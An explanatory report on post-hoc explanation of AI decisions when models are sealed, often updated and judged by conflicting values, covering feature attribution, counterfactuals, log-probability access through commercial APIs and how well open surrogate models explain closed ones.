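# Explaining AI decisions when models are sealed, often updated and judged by conflicting values

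## What is a post-hoc explanation, and what does it need from the model?

A post-hoc explanation is an account of an AI system's output, produced afterwards by a method separate from the system's own computation. For example, after a bank's software refuses a loan, a second program might vary the application, record how the result changes, and report that the applicant's debt counted most against her. The field that develops such methods is called explainable AI, but its aim is older than the name. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) traces that aim to MYCIN, a 1970s medical system with its own explanation component. The paper also notes the irony that the modern approach deals with the complexity of one algorithm by adding another.

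### Models, weights and access

The core of such a system is a model, a function that machine learning has fitted to data. It takes an application, an image or a sentence and produces a score, a label or more text. The result depends on the model's architecture, which is the layout of the calculation, and its weights, which are the numbers that training has set. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes weights as parameters for the strength of the connections between a network's nodes. A simple credit-scoring model may have a handful of weights, while a large language model may have billions.

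People call a model a black box either because its function is too complicated for anyone to follow or because its owner keeps it secret, a distinction Rudin (2018) draws in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Rudin's remedy for the complexity is an inherently interpretable model, one simple or constrained enough for people to follow directly, such as a short list of if-then rules. This approach long seemed out of reach for language models, but that is changing. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model with a layer of human-readable concepts just before its output. Its average benchmark performance came within about 10% of that of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Still, they acknowledge that the widespread practice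 is to train the most capable model possible and try to explain it afterwards.

How much an explainer can do depends on access to the model. The provider makes or serves the model, the deployer uses it for decisions, and the affected person is the subject of those decisions. A provider can inspect the weights. A deployer often has only an API (application programming interface), which lets it send inputs to a hosted model and receive outputs. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) distinguishes such closed models from open-weight ones, for which the developer supplies the full weights, the architecture and enough code to run the model on any input. A model is sealed to anyone who must explain it without seeing its weights or internal activity. A credit model can therefore be sealed to the bank that rents it even though the firm that built it can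 inspect its weights.

Access to a language model can vary even through an API. Most of these models produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step they compute a probability for every possible next token. The log-probability is the logarithm of that probability, so zero means certainty and more negative numbers mean less likely tokens. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) shows an API returning these values for a model that sorts headlines into four categories. For a headline about a tennis champion's debut with a symphony orchestra, the model answered "Art" with a log-probability of −0.028, or 97.2%, while "Sports" got −4.28, or 1.4%. These numbers are far more useful for explaining the decision than the label alone. Deleting the word "orchestra" may leave the label unchanged but lower its log-probability, which is evidence of what the word contributed.

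### Feature attribution

An invented example makes the main methods easy to compare. A lender scores applicants as income minus twice debt, both in thousands, and approves anyone who scores 20 or more. An applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 10 scores 30 − 20 = 10, so the lender refuses her. This rule is easy to understand without a post-hoc method, so we can use it to check the methods.

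Feature attribution scores each part of the input by how much it changed the output, compared with the output for a reference input called the baseline. Suppose the baseline is an applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 5, who scores 30. The refused applicant scores 20 points lower, and the attribution divides that difference between her income and her debt.

Leave-one-out is the most direct way to do it. The explainer resets one feature to its baseline value, keeps the rest, and queries the model again. With an income of 40 and her actual debt, the applicant would score 20 instead of 10, so her income accounts for −10. With a debt of 5 and her actual income, she would also score 20, so her debt accounts for −10. For text, the explainer deletes, masks or replaces one token at a time. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, groups these perturbation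 methods separately from gradient methods, which calculate how sensitive the output is to small changes in the model's internal representation of each token. Unlike gradient methods, perturbation methods don't require access to the model's internals, only its answers to queries.

Leave-one-out goes wrong when features act together. Suppose the lender's API returns only "approve" or "refuse", and restoring either income or debt alone to its baseline value turns the refusal into an approval. Leave-one-out then attributes the whole refusal to income and the whole refusal to debt, so it counts the same refusal twice.

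The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the gains of a cooperative game, avoids the double count. The explainer starts from the baseline, switches the features to their actual values one by one, notes how much each switch changes the output, and averages over every possible order. If income switches first, the score falls to 20 and the approval stands, so the later switch of debt causes the refusal. In the reverse order, income causes it. Each feature gets half the blame. For the numerical score the order makes no difference, and the attribution is −10 for income and −10 for debt, which together make up the full 20-point gap. In general, for a set of features F, the value of feature i is

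φᵢ = Σ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)],

where the sum runs over every subset S of the other features, and f(S) is the output when the features in S have their actual values and the remaining ones do not.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, turned this into SHAP, now one of the standard tools. They proved that, among explanations that add up one term per feature, only the Shapley values satisfy three conditions. The terms must sum to the model's output; a missing feature must get zero; and if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its attribution must not fall. SHAP usually measures from the average prediction over a background population instead of a single reference applicant. For a linear model with independent features, each feature's value is its weight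 times its distance from the average. With the reference applicant in place of the average, that rule gives 1 × (30 − 40) = −10 for the lender's income term and −2 × (10 − 5) = −10 for debt. More complex models need much more computation, because the number of subsets doubles with every added feature, so in practice SHAP estimates the values from a sample. The uniqueness proof assumes a fixed way of treating absent features, and a different baseline yields different numbers.

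LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), produces a similar kind of explanation by a different method. It generates many altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a simple model, typically a weighted sum of a few features, to the results. Copies close to the original count for more, so the simple model only has to match the complex one near that input. In one of the paper's examples, a text classifier that told posts about atheism from posts about Christianity was right 94% of the time on held-out data, yet LIME traced a prediction to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers and have no bearing on religion. The accuracy figure alone would not have revealed this fault. LIME needs many queries to the model, and in the paper's timing test each explanation used 5,000 altered copies.

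### Counterfactual explanation

The attributions above don't include the lender's threshold. They tell the applicant that her income and debt each lowered her score by 10 points compared with a reference person, but not that 10 points in total would have been enough for approval. A counterfactual explanation provides this information by stating what change in the input would have produced a different output. In this case, the lender would have approved the loan if her income had been 40 or her debt had been 5.

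Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed using counterfactuals to explain automated decisions under European data protection law. They define an ideal counterfactual as one that changes the input as little as possible, which requires a way to measure the size of a change. Reducing debt by five thousand involves a smaller sum than raising income by ten thousand, but it may be harder for someone with no savings and a promotion coming. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend giving people several counterfactuals, chosen with regard to what they can change. The literature uses the term "recourse" for steps a person can take to obtain a better decision. Counterfactuals appeal to companies because they describe how a decision depended on facts outside the model without trying to convey its internal logic.

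### Faithful and plausible explanations

Suppose the lender's letter instead gives the applicant's short time in her current job as the reason. She may well believe it, since many lenders consider job tenure, but this lender's rule does not include it. The explanation is plausible (it convinces its reader) but not faithful (it does not match what drove the output). In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn that researchers often conflate the two, and give the example of a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending along with an explanation. If the judge takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning, a convincing but false one may be the worst case.

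Asking people whether an explanation seems right therefore measures only plausibility. Measuring whether it helps them doesn't test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is correct and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with it, even though every highlight would be false. Sun treats utility, the degree to which an explanation helps people reach their goals, as a third property alongside plausibility and faithfulness. Tests of faithfulness have to check the explanation against the model itself. One common test erases the parts of the input that the explanation ranks highest and checks whether the output changes, then erases the lowest-ranked parts and checks that the output stays the same.

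Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation cannot be fully faithful to a complex model, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be that model, and nobody would need the original. Matching outputs is not enough either, since two models can agree on nearly every case and use different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use age and criminal history, which correlate with race, and not race directly. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that perfect faithfulness is unattainable, and conclude that researchers should measure how faithful an explanation is for particular tasks or regions of the input. That seems the more useful standard for individual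 decisions, since an applicant who is refused needs an explanation that holds for her case and others close to it, and some evidence that it does.

### Who asks, and what for

Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues (2020) brought together 33 participants from industry, law, policy and research, and reported in *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* that explanation techniques at the time mainly served developers debugging their own models, not the public or regulators. Later work has paid more attention to other audiences. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) distinguishes developers, operators, validators such as auditors, and the subjects of decisions. Wachter and colleagues list three aims for the subjects: to understand a decision, to contest it, and to learn what would change it. They add that legal scholars look to explanations to assess lawfulness and clarify liability, which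 are a court's concerns.

| Who asks | What for | A question about the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | To find errors and improve the model | Does the score weigh debt as intended? |
| Deployer | To decide when to rely on the model, and to justify decisions to customers | Can staff defend this refusal? |
| Affected person | To understand the decision, contest it or obtain a better one | What would have won approval? |
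| Auditor or regulator | To check fairness, risk and compliance | Does the debt term disadvantage a protected group? |
| Court | To judge whether a past decision was lawful and who is liable | What rule did the lender apply on that date? |

One explanation rarely serves every audience. Martens and colleagues note that the detail a developer needs can overwhelm an ordinary user, while a version simple enough for the user may not meet a regulator's requirements.

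### Three assumptions, three constraints

All these methods need a level of access to the model that is easy to get in a laboratory. Gradient methods require the weights. Leave-one-out, SHAP and LIME require many queries, and they work best when the model returns a score or log-probability rather than only a verdict. A counterfactual search can work with verdicts alone, but it also needs many queries. When a model is sealed, this access can't be assumed, because the owner withholds the weights and may also limit queries or hide scores.

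Post-hoc explanations also need the model to stay the same, so frequent updates limit them. LIME's altered copies don't give a coherent result if the model changes during the probing, and even a correct explanation describes only the version of the model it was made for. Wachter and colleagues tie their advice on future results to the current decision-making model, so the advice that an income of 40 wins approval holds only until the lender's rule changes. *IoXT* (2026), a paper on networked sensors and devices, points out that once someone has retrained a model after an incident, its present state cannot be assumed to explain what it did before, so the explanation needs a timestamp.

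Finally, people have to agree on which question the explanation should answer. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) observes that a SHAP display exists only after someone has chosen a background distribution, which for the lender means choosing whom to compare the applicant with. Martens and colleagues separate "why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy", and only the first is a question about the model. The applicant may care most about her next application, an auditor about equal treatment, and the lender about keeping its rule hard to game. These people hold conflicting values. Value pluralism is the view that there are several basic values, which can conflict and do not reduce to one master value. On this view, more data about the model need not bring them to agree on which explanation the lender owes.

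## What can be explained from inputs and outputs alone?

An outsider can still experiment on a sealed model by sending it inputs and reading the replies. How much each experiment reveals depends on the form of the reply. Researchers usually distinguish black-box access (text only), grey-box access (text and some log-probabilities) and white-box access (the model's internals). The table divides white-box access further because a provider could share some internals and keep the rest private.

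| Access | What the explainer receives | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | A label or generated text | Counterfactual searches; leave-one-out, SHAP and LIME with estimated scores |
| Top log-probabilities | Values for a few of the likeliest next tokens | The same methods with a measured score for each query |
| Gradients and activations | The output's sensitivity to each input token, and the network's internal activity | Gradient attribution; study of internal representations |
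| Full weights | The whole model, to run and alter | Experiments on the internals; unlimited queries to a copy that never changes |
| Training records | The data and the history of training | Tracing an output to the examples that shaped it |

A company can publish a model's weights but keep its training data secret. Outsiders can then examine the model's internals, but they can't look up the examples that trained it to refuse requests.

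### What current APIs return

For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to all 813 endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to models from more than 60 providers, to find out how many offer log-probabilities. Of the 710 endpoints that answered, 164 (23%) returned log-probabilities on request, for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. These endpoints included all the available xAI models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series and many open-weight models. The researchers wanted log-probabilities to detect changes in hosted models, but the same data can also be used to explain a model's outputs.

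Access to the best-known commercial models is patchier. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) left the Claude and GPT-5 families out of its experiments because neither gave users any log-probabilities. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, the Chinese edition of a guide for developers who come from OpenAI's software, does list the log-probability field as "ignored" for Claude. But the statement is too broad for GPT-5. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, developers who compared their tests around March 2026 got log-probabilities from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, though several of these models returned a server error when asked for more than one top token.

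According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove log-probability requests unless they switch off reasoning, the intermediate text that many models write before they answer. Developers can switch it off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. According to *OpenAI*, a documentation page for the third-party programming library AI SDK, GPT-6 and later models accept no log-probability requests. OpenAI is the better authority on its own API, but the library deletes the requests, so developers who rely on it get no log-probabilities from these models.

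Google offered log-probabilities for Gemini, then withdrew them from the 3.x models. Dong (2025) announced the feature in July 2025 in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, telling developers that the model's reasoning was "no longer a black box". A user later reported, in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, that requests for log-probabilities from Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had stopped working from one day to the next. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a post on Google's forum, the developer J_Kvt asked whether this was a bug and was told that the change was intended. Providers have a reason for caution, because outsiders have used log-probabilities to recover hidden prompts and even one layer of a proprietary model, as Chauvin and colleagues note.

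Reasoning also causes a problem that would remain even if the API returned more information. The probability of a reasoning model's final word depends on the text it has just written. One run may lead to a near-certain approval and the next to a near-certain refusal, so the log-probability from a single run describes only that run. Switching reasoning off gives a usable number again, but a lender that decides with reasoning on would then be explaining a configuration it does not use.

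### Why log-odds work through an API

Where log-probabilities are available, a small piece of algebra makes them surprisingly informative. At each step a language model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It converts the logit z_t of token t into a probability by exponentiating it and dividing by the sum over the whole vocabulary:

P(t) = exp(z_t) / Σ_s exp(z_s)

Taking logarithms gives log P(t) = z_t − C, where C = log Σ_s exp(z_s) is the normalising constant. An outsider cannot calculate C from 5 or 20 log-probabilities, because it depends on every logit in the vocabulary. It also differs from one input to the next, so a rise in the log-probability of "approve" might reflect a higher logit for that word or lower logits for unrelated ones. But C is the same for all tokens at a given step, and Chlenski and colleagues use the fact that it cancels when one log-probability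 is subtracted from another:

log P(approve) − log P(refuse) = (z_approve − C) − (z_refuse − C) = z_approve − z_refuse

This difference, the log-odds, equals the difference between two of the model's internal scores, and the outsider has obtained it from outputs alone. It doesn't matter if the model gives some probability to other words. Probabilities of 0.63 for "approve" and 0.27 for "refuse" give the same log-odds, 0.85, as 0.7 and 0.3.

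Suppose a lender has a language model read a loan application of ten sentences and answer "approve" or "refuse". The model gives "approve" a probability of 0.7 and "refuse" 0.3, so the log-odds of approval are log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. The explainer deletes the sentence "I have held my job for nine years" and submits the rest. The probabilities are now 0.4 and 0.6, so the log-odds are log(0.4/0.6) ≈ −0.41. The difference, about 1.25, is the sentence's leave-one-out attribution. It means that including the sentence multiplies the odds of approval by e^1.25 ≈ 3.5, from 2/3 to 7/3. Repeating this for every sentence takes eleven calls, one for the full application and ten for the shortened versions.

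Chlenski and colleagues did the same on a larger scale with 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages, removing 27,516 segments one at a time. They describe the result as the causal effect of changing the input, which is less than a full account of the mechanism. The log-odds reflect the model's internal state only along the direction that separates the two answers, so a deletion that changes the state greatly, but only in other directions, gets an attribution of zero.

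Some practical problems remain. The model may spread its probability over "approve", "Approve" and similar variants, so the explainer has to add their probabilities together. If "refuse" is missing from the returned list, its log-probability can be no higher than the lowest value there, so the explainer learns only a bound on the log-odds. The log-probabilities also vary between identical requests, which Chauvin and colleagues trace to the other requests in the same server batch and to differences in hardware and software. The explainer therefore needs to repeat the measurement several times before relying on a small attribution.

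### When the API returns only text

Without log-probabilities, the explainer has to estimate the 0.7 by submitting the same application many times and counting the approvals. For n independent samples of an answer with probability p, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.7 and n = 100, it is √(0.21/100) ≈ 0.046, so the estimate will usually fall between 0.61 and 0.79. Sampling the full application and its ten shortened versions 100 times each takes 1,100 calls instead of eleven.

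Even 1,100 calls give only a rough answer. The standard error of the difference in log-odds is about 0.30, so the attribution of 1.25 has a margin of roughly 0.6 either way, and a sentence with a true attribution of 0.3 could not be reliably distinguished from one with no effect. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 takes about nine times as many samples, or nearly 10,000 calls for one decision. Attributions are even harder to estimate when the model is confident. If it approves an application 99% of the time, more than a third of 100-sample batches will contain no refusals, and the log-odds then have no finite estimate.

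The samples must also reflect the model's own probabilities. Many APIs have a temperature setting, which divides the logits before the model converts them into probabilities. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. At temperatures near zero, the model almost always gives its most likely answer, so an answer with a probability of 0.7 looks the same as one with a probability of 0.99. Anthropic prevents this problem on Claude 4.7 and later models by rejecting temperatures below 1. Its OpenAI-compatible interface returns only one sample per call.

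Counting works for decisions with a few possible labels, but a paragraph of advice has no labels to count, so the explainer has to measure how much the text changes. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (Dehghani, 2025) does this with a statistical distance between the model's outputs for the original prompt and for altered ones. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) adapted LIME for the same purpose in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*. Their version deletes random groups of sentences from the prompt and scores each new reply by how well it preserves the output sentence under study. A prompt of 15 sentences has 32,768 possible subsets, so they capped queries at 1,000 per prompt.

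### Energy-based sentence attribution

Rezaee and colleagues built that version of LIME to compare with their own method, which queries the sealed model in advance. Their method trains a small network on the model's past replies and uses it to explain new ones.

The first step is to collect 20,000 prompts with the sealed model's replies, split both into sentences, and convert each sentence into a vector that represents its meaning. A network then learns to give every prompt and reply an energy, a single number that is low when the two belong together and high when they do not. It learns by contrast. In some training examples, a human or an older language model has answered the same prompt, which teaches the network the sealed model's style. In others, part of a prompt is paired with part of the reply to a different prompt, which teaches it which sentences depend on which. For each genuine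 pair, training minimises

−log [ h(genuine) / (h(genuine) + Σ h(false)) ], with h = exp(−energy/τ),

where the sum runs over the false pairs and τ is a constant, here 0.1. The loss is small when the genuine pair has much lower energy than the false ones.

Training on style alone was nearly useless for attribution. In a test with 500 cases based on GPT-4o-mini's replies, the network had to identify which of two prompt sentences on the same topic supported an output sentence. Accuracy was 57.2% for a network trained only on style, 84.2% for one trained only on dependence, and 95.4% for one trained on both.

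In the second step, another network, the interpreter, learns to select the prompt sentences behind a chosen output sentence. It is trained so that the selected sentences have low energy with the output sentence and the remaining ones have high energy with it, with a small penalty for each sentence selected. Every few rounds, the researchers send shortened prompts to the sealed model and use its outputs to update the energy network. Once trained, the interpreter needs no further calls to the sealed model.

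The main test of faithfulness used two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, but treated them as sealed. The researchers had each model write short biographies from lists of facts. They then gave it only the selected facts and measured how far the new text supported the original output sentence, and repeated this with only the remaining facts. The faithfulness gap is the first score minus the second, and a higher gap is better.

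| Method, using text only | Gap for Llama | Gap for Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Energy-based interpreter | 0.108 | 0.228 |
| LIME | 0.131 | 0.250 |
| The model's explanation of itself | 0.066 | 0.289 |
| Matching words between prompt and output | 0.060 | 0.180 |
| Random selection | −0.244 | −0.283 |

The interpreter comes close to LIME but does not beat it. Rezaee and colleagues write that it does better than the models' explanations of themselves, but this is true only for Llama, not for Gemma. The results also depend heavily on the measure. When they compared the texts by the similarity of their sentence vectors, the interpreter's gap fell to 0.023 for both models, while LIME scored about 0.30. They attribute LIME's lead to overlapping words, and prefer the first measure because it allows for paraphrase. But the first measure ignores the verdict "neither supported nor contradicted", so a text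 that omits a fact may still get a middling score. For Llama, LIME with access to log-probabilities scored 0.149 on the first measure, slightly more than the 0.131 it scored with text alone.

The case for the interpreter is therefore that it needs fewer queries when there are many prompts to explain. Training took 20,000 queries and about 30 hours on two modest graphics processors. LIME, at 1,000 queries per prompt, uses as many queries after 20 prompts. The interpreter could suit an auditor with thousands of similar outputs to check, but it doesn't help an applicant with one refusal. It also has to be retrained for each model and type of task. The study included one commercial model, GPT-4o-mini, but there it tested only whether the interpreter agreed with other language models about which prompt sentences mattered. Their ratings can differ sharply. For a reply about petrol for a Nissan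 Versa, the interpreter gave 0.88 of the weight to the heading "fuel octane", while two language models gave the heading nothing and put 0.7 on the question below it. There is no record of what actually caused the reply, so the test can't show which weighting is more accurate.

### Where deletion misleads

Deleting a sentence can change more than the fact in question. Without the sentence about the applicant's job, the application may look incomplete, and the model may reject it for that reason. If the next sentence begins with "It", the pronoun may no longer refer to anything. The attribution of 1.25 then mixes the effect of nine years' employment with the effect of an odd document, of a kind that was rare in the model's training data. Rezaee and colleagues work with whole sentences partly because deleting single tokens damages the grammar even more. An explainer can also replace the sentence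 with "I have held my job for one month". The application still reads naturally, but the comparison is now between nine years and one month rather than between nine years and no information about employment. Either comparison can be useful if the explanation states which one it makes.

Leave-one-out can miss a cause altogether when two sentences convey the same fact, as well as count one cause twice, as it did with income and debt. Suppose the application says both "I am a permanent employee of the hospital" and "My contract there has no end date". Deleting either sentence leaves the log-odds at 0.85, since the other still conveys the fact, but deleting both lowers them to −0.41. Leave-one-out gives each sentence zero, as if the applicant's job security had no influence, while Shapley values give each about 0.63. Finding such pairs in an application of ten sentences means testing 45 more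 deletions, for a total of 56 calls with log-probabilities, or 5,600 without them at 100 samples each. Testing every subset takes 1,024 calls with log-probabilities and more than 100,000 without.

Attributing an output to parts of the input, however carefully, leaves some questions unanswered. In one of Rezaee and colleagues' examples, the facts given to Llama credited a baseball player with 99 home runs and 377 runs batted in, but the biography it wrote gave him 379 home runs and 999 runs batted in. An attribution that pointed to the line of statistics would be correct but would not explain why the model got the numbers wrong.

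### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Mathematics also limits what attributions can establish. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, a 2024 paper by Blair Bilodeau, Natasha Jaques, Pang Wei Koh and Been Kim, proves that any attribution method that is both complete and linear can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves near a given input, when the class of possible models is rich enough, as it is for neural networks. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the actual output and the baseline output. It is linear if the scores for the sum of two models are the sums of their separate scores. SHAP and integrated gradients, a popular gradient method, have both properties. The result covers practical tasks such as recommending recourse and detecting a model's reliance on irrelevant features.

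A lender that scores applicants on income alone shows how this can happen. The reference applicant earns 40 thousand and scores 30, and the refused applicant earns 30 thousand and scores 20. Because income is the only feature, completeness requires its attribution to be the full difference, −10. But many functions pass through those two points. In one, the score rises steadily with income. In another, it dips just above 30 thousand, perhaps because many borrowers with such incomes in the training data defaulted, and then rises. A small pay rise would raise the refused applicant's score in the first case and lower it in the second, yet the attribution is −10 in both. Leave-one-out is not complete in general, so the theorem does not directly cover it, but it also gives −10 here.

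The theorems show what can go wrong across a whole class of models but do not prove that SHAP misleads about any particular one. For the simple lending rule of income minus twice debt, the attributions point in the right direction. But someone outside a sealed model usually can't tell whether its function is that well behaved. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model about that directly. To learn whether earning 32 thousand would help, the explainer submits the application again with that income and compares the results. This takes two calls with log-probabilities, or about 200 with text alone, but answers the question only for that change in income.

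## Can an open model explain a closed one?

An explainer who can't run thousands of queries on a sealed model, or who wants to look inside it, can study a different model instead, usually an open-weight one. The explainer finds out what drives this surrogate's answer and infers that the same thing drives the sealed model's answer. Language models learn from similar text and often agree, which gives the inference some support. But two models can give the same answer for different reasons, just as two loan officers can when they refuse the same applicant.

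Early results were encouraging. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) used small Llama models to approximate the leave-one-out attributions of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Each small model scored the large model's answer with and without each sentence of the source text. The resulting attributions had a correlation with the large model's of 0.94 for a surrogate with eight billion parameters and 0.88 for one with one billion. However, all these models came from the same developer, and someone explaining a commercial model will usually need a surrogate from a different one.

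### Measuring agreement

Chlenski and colleagues tested the surrogate strategy on eleven models from four families: four Llama models, four Qwen models, two GPT models (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1) and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Their main test was the deletion experiment described earlier, which uses true-or-false questions from the BoolQ benchmark. A segment is a sentence of the passage, the question or the instructions.

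They measure agreement with the squared correlation, r², which is the share of the variation in one model's numbers that a straight-line rescaling of the other's can account for. The rescaling matters because GPT-4.1's log-odds can exceed 30 while those of the smallest Llama stay below 10. For a surrogate S and a target T, the measures are:

- prediction fidelity = r²(ℓ_S, ℓ_T)
- attribution fidelity = r²(Δℓ_S, Δℓ_T)
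- mechanistic fidelity = r²(m_S, m_T)
- cross-level fidelity = r²(m_S, Δℓ_T)

Here ℓ is the log-odds of "true" over "false", Δℓ is the change in ℓ when the explainer deletes a segment, and m is a signal from inside the model. Measuring prediction and attribution fidelity requires only log-probabilities. Mechanistic fidelity requires the internals of both models, so the researchers could measure it only among five open models. Cross-level fidelity requires internals from the surrogate only.

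Suppose a sealed model and an open surrogate both approve a loan application with log-odds of 0.85. Deleting the sentence about the applicant's job lowers the sealed model's log-odds by 1.25 and the surrogate's by 0.1. Deleting the sentence about her savings lowers the sealed model's by 0.1 and the surrogate's by 1.25. Although the predictions match, an explanation taken from the surrogate would attribute the sealed model's decision mainly to her savings, when it depended mainly on her job.

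| Fidelity | What it compares | Median, sentences | Median, words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Log-odds | 0.718 | 0.719 |
| Attribution | Changes in log-odds after the same deletion | 0.451 | 0.168 |
| Mechanistic | Average attention to the same segment | 0.904 | 0.801 |
| Mechanistic | Size of the internal change after a deletion | 0.843 | 0.538 |
| Mechanistic | Alignment of that change with the answer | 0.201 | 0.019 |
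| Cross-level | Surrogate's attention and target's attributions | 0.002 | 0.002 |

On BoolQ sentences, prediction fidelity exceeded attribution fidelity for all 55 pairs of models. Attribution fidelity ranged from 0.031 to 0.826, with the highest value between two versions of Llama 70B. Its median was 0.404 for an open surrogate and a closed target, the case most relevant here. Across seven test settings, including reading-comprehension and logical-inference benchmarks, prediction fidelity was higher than attribution fidelity in 360 of 385 comparisons. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) found a similar gap outside language models, where models with identical predictions on tabular data can give very different attributions.

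Interpreting an agreement of 0.451 requires knowing what chance and perfect agreement would look like. Chlenski and colleagues estimated chance agreement by shuffling one model's attributions among segments with the same role and position, the same correct answer and the same answers from both models. The median agreement after shuffling was 0.175, nearly all of it due to the question, since deleting the question pushes any model away from its answer. For passage sentences alone, chance agreement was 0.017 and actual agreement was 0.404, so these sentences better test whether two models respond to the same evidence. The researchers also ran every model five more times to estimate the highest agreement possible given random variation. Even the noisiest pair could have reached 0.913, so random variation in hosted models explains almost none of the shortfall.

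Both bounds apply to sentences, so the word-level figure of 0.168 doesn't mean that models agree less than they would by chance. Noise doesn't explain the drop either, because the figure for open models, which give identical results every time, fell just as far, from 0.399 to 0.165. A surrogate that helps find an influential sentence may therefore be a poor guide to the influential word within it.

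Even between similar models, the result depends on the task. The *AttriBoT* correlation between Llama 8B and Llama 70B was 0.94, or 0.88 when squared. On BoolQ, the median attribution fidelity between Llama 8B and three larger Llamas was only 0.450. A likely reason is that the *AttriBoT* test required facts from the source text. Deleting the only sentence that contains a name makes the name less likely for almost any competent model, but a true-or-false verdict can depend on more finely balanced evidence.

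### Why attention patterns mislead

For each token it processes, a language model computes attention weights, which determine how much it draws on each earlier token. These weights seem to offer a ready-made explanation, because they show which sentences the model drew on most. They are also very similar between models. Even the smallest Qwen model, whose predictions and attributions matched no other model's, attended to much the same text as the larger Qwen models.

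This agreement is almost useless for explaining the answer. A surrogate's attention accounted for about 0.2% of the variation in another model's attributions. The comparison is slightly unfair, because attention is never negative, while a sentence can count for or against an answer. Average attention explained 20% of the variation in the size of the effect, regardless of its direction, but part of that came from the question, which gets the most attention and has the largest effect. On passage sentences alone, the figure was about 14%.

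An attribution depends on both the size of the internal change after a deletion and how closely that change aligns with the direction that separates the two answers. Models agreed much more on the size (0.843) than on the alignment (0.201). Much of the agreement on size arose because deleting an instruction disturbs every model. On passage sentences, agreement on size fell to 0.599, but the size of the surrogate's internal change still explained 42.5% of the variation in the size of another model's attributions. A surrogate's internals can therefore suggest which evidence matters to the target, but they are much less reliable for determining which answer that evidence favours.

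*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) finds a similar boundary between models' earlier and later layers. The similarity between models' representations was 0.875 before the point of decision and 0.274 after it. According to the paper, findings about how models process their input should carry over between architectures, but findings about reasoning in the later layers should not. Using an open model to learn how a sealed one reasons therefore relies on the findings least likely to transfer.

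### How much of the gap is real?

Pooling the prompts accounts for part of the gap between 0.718 and 0.451, so the gap overstates how much more models agree on answers than on the reasons for them. Competent models give high log-odds when the correct answer is "true" and low log-odds when it is "false", so their log-odds correlate strongly across all prompts even if their confidence varies independently within each group. Pooling does little to raise the correlation between attributions, because attributions are differences between log-odds.

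| Prompts included | Prediction | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| "True", and both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| "False", and both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

The gap between prediction agreement and attribution agreement narrows or disappears among prompts with the same correct answer, and it reverses when both models also answer correctly. The reversal calls for some caution, because keeping only prompts that both models answer correctly restricts the range of their log-odds. But these breakdowns by answer and correctness undermine the idea that models generally share their confidence and not their reasons. The finding that attribution agreement is modest still holds. Prediction fidelity also remains useful for choosing a surrogate, because model pairs that ranked high on it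 usually ranked high on attribution agreement too (a rank correlation of 0.94).

### When Qwen explains GPT-4o

An average over thousands of prompts may hide cases where a surrogate works well. Chlenski and colleagues looked for such cases with Qwen 2.5-14B, the best open surrogate for GPT-4o in their study. For each prompt, they calculated how strongly Qwen's answer depended on a single sentence in the passage, which they call its support. They then checked whether the same sentence most influenced both models' answers.

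On the third of prompts with the highest support, the two models matched 82% of the time, compared with 47% on the rest. On these high-support prompts, picking a sentence at random would have matched 29% of the time, and picking the sentence that shared the most words with the question would have matched 63% of the time, 19 percentage points less than Qwen. Qwen matched each of the six hosted models 76–86% of the time on these prompts, about as often as two hosted models typically matched each other (78%).

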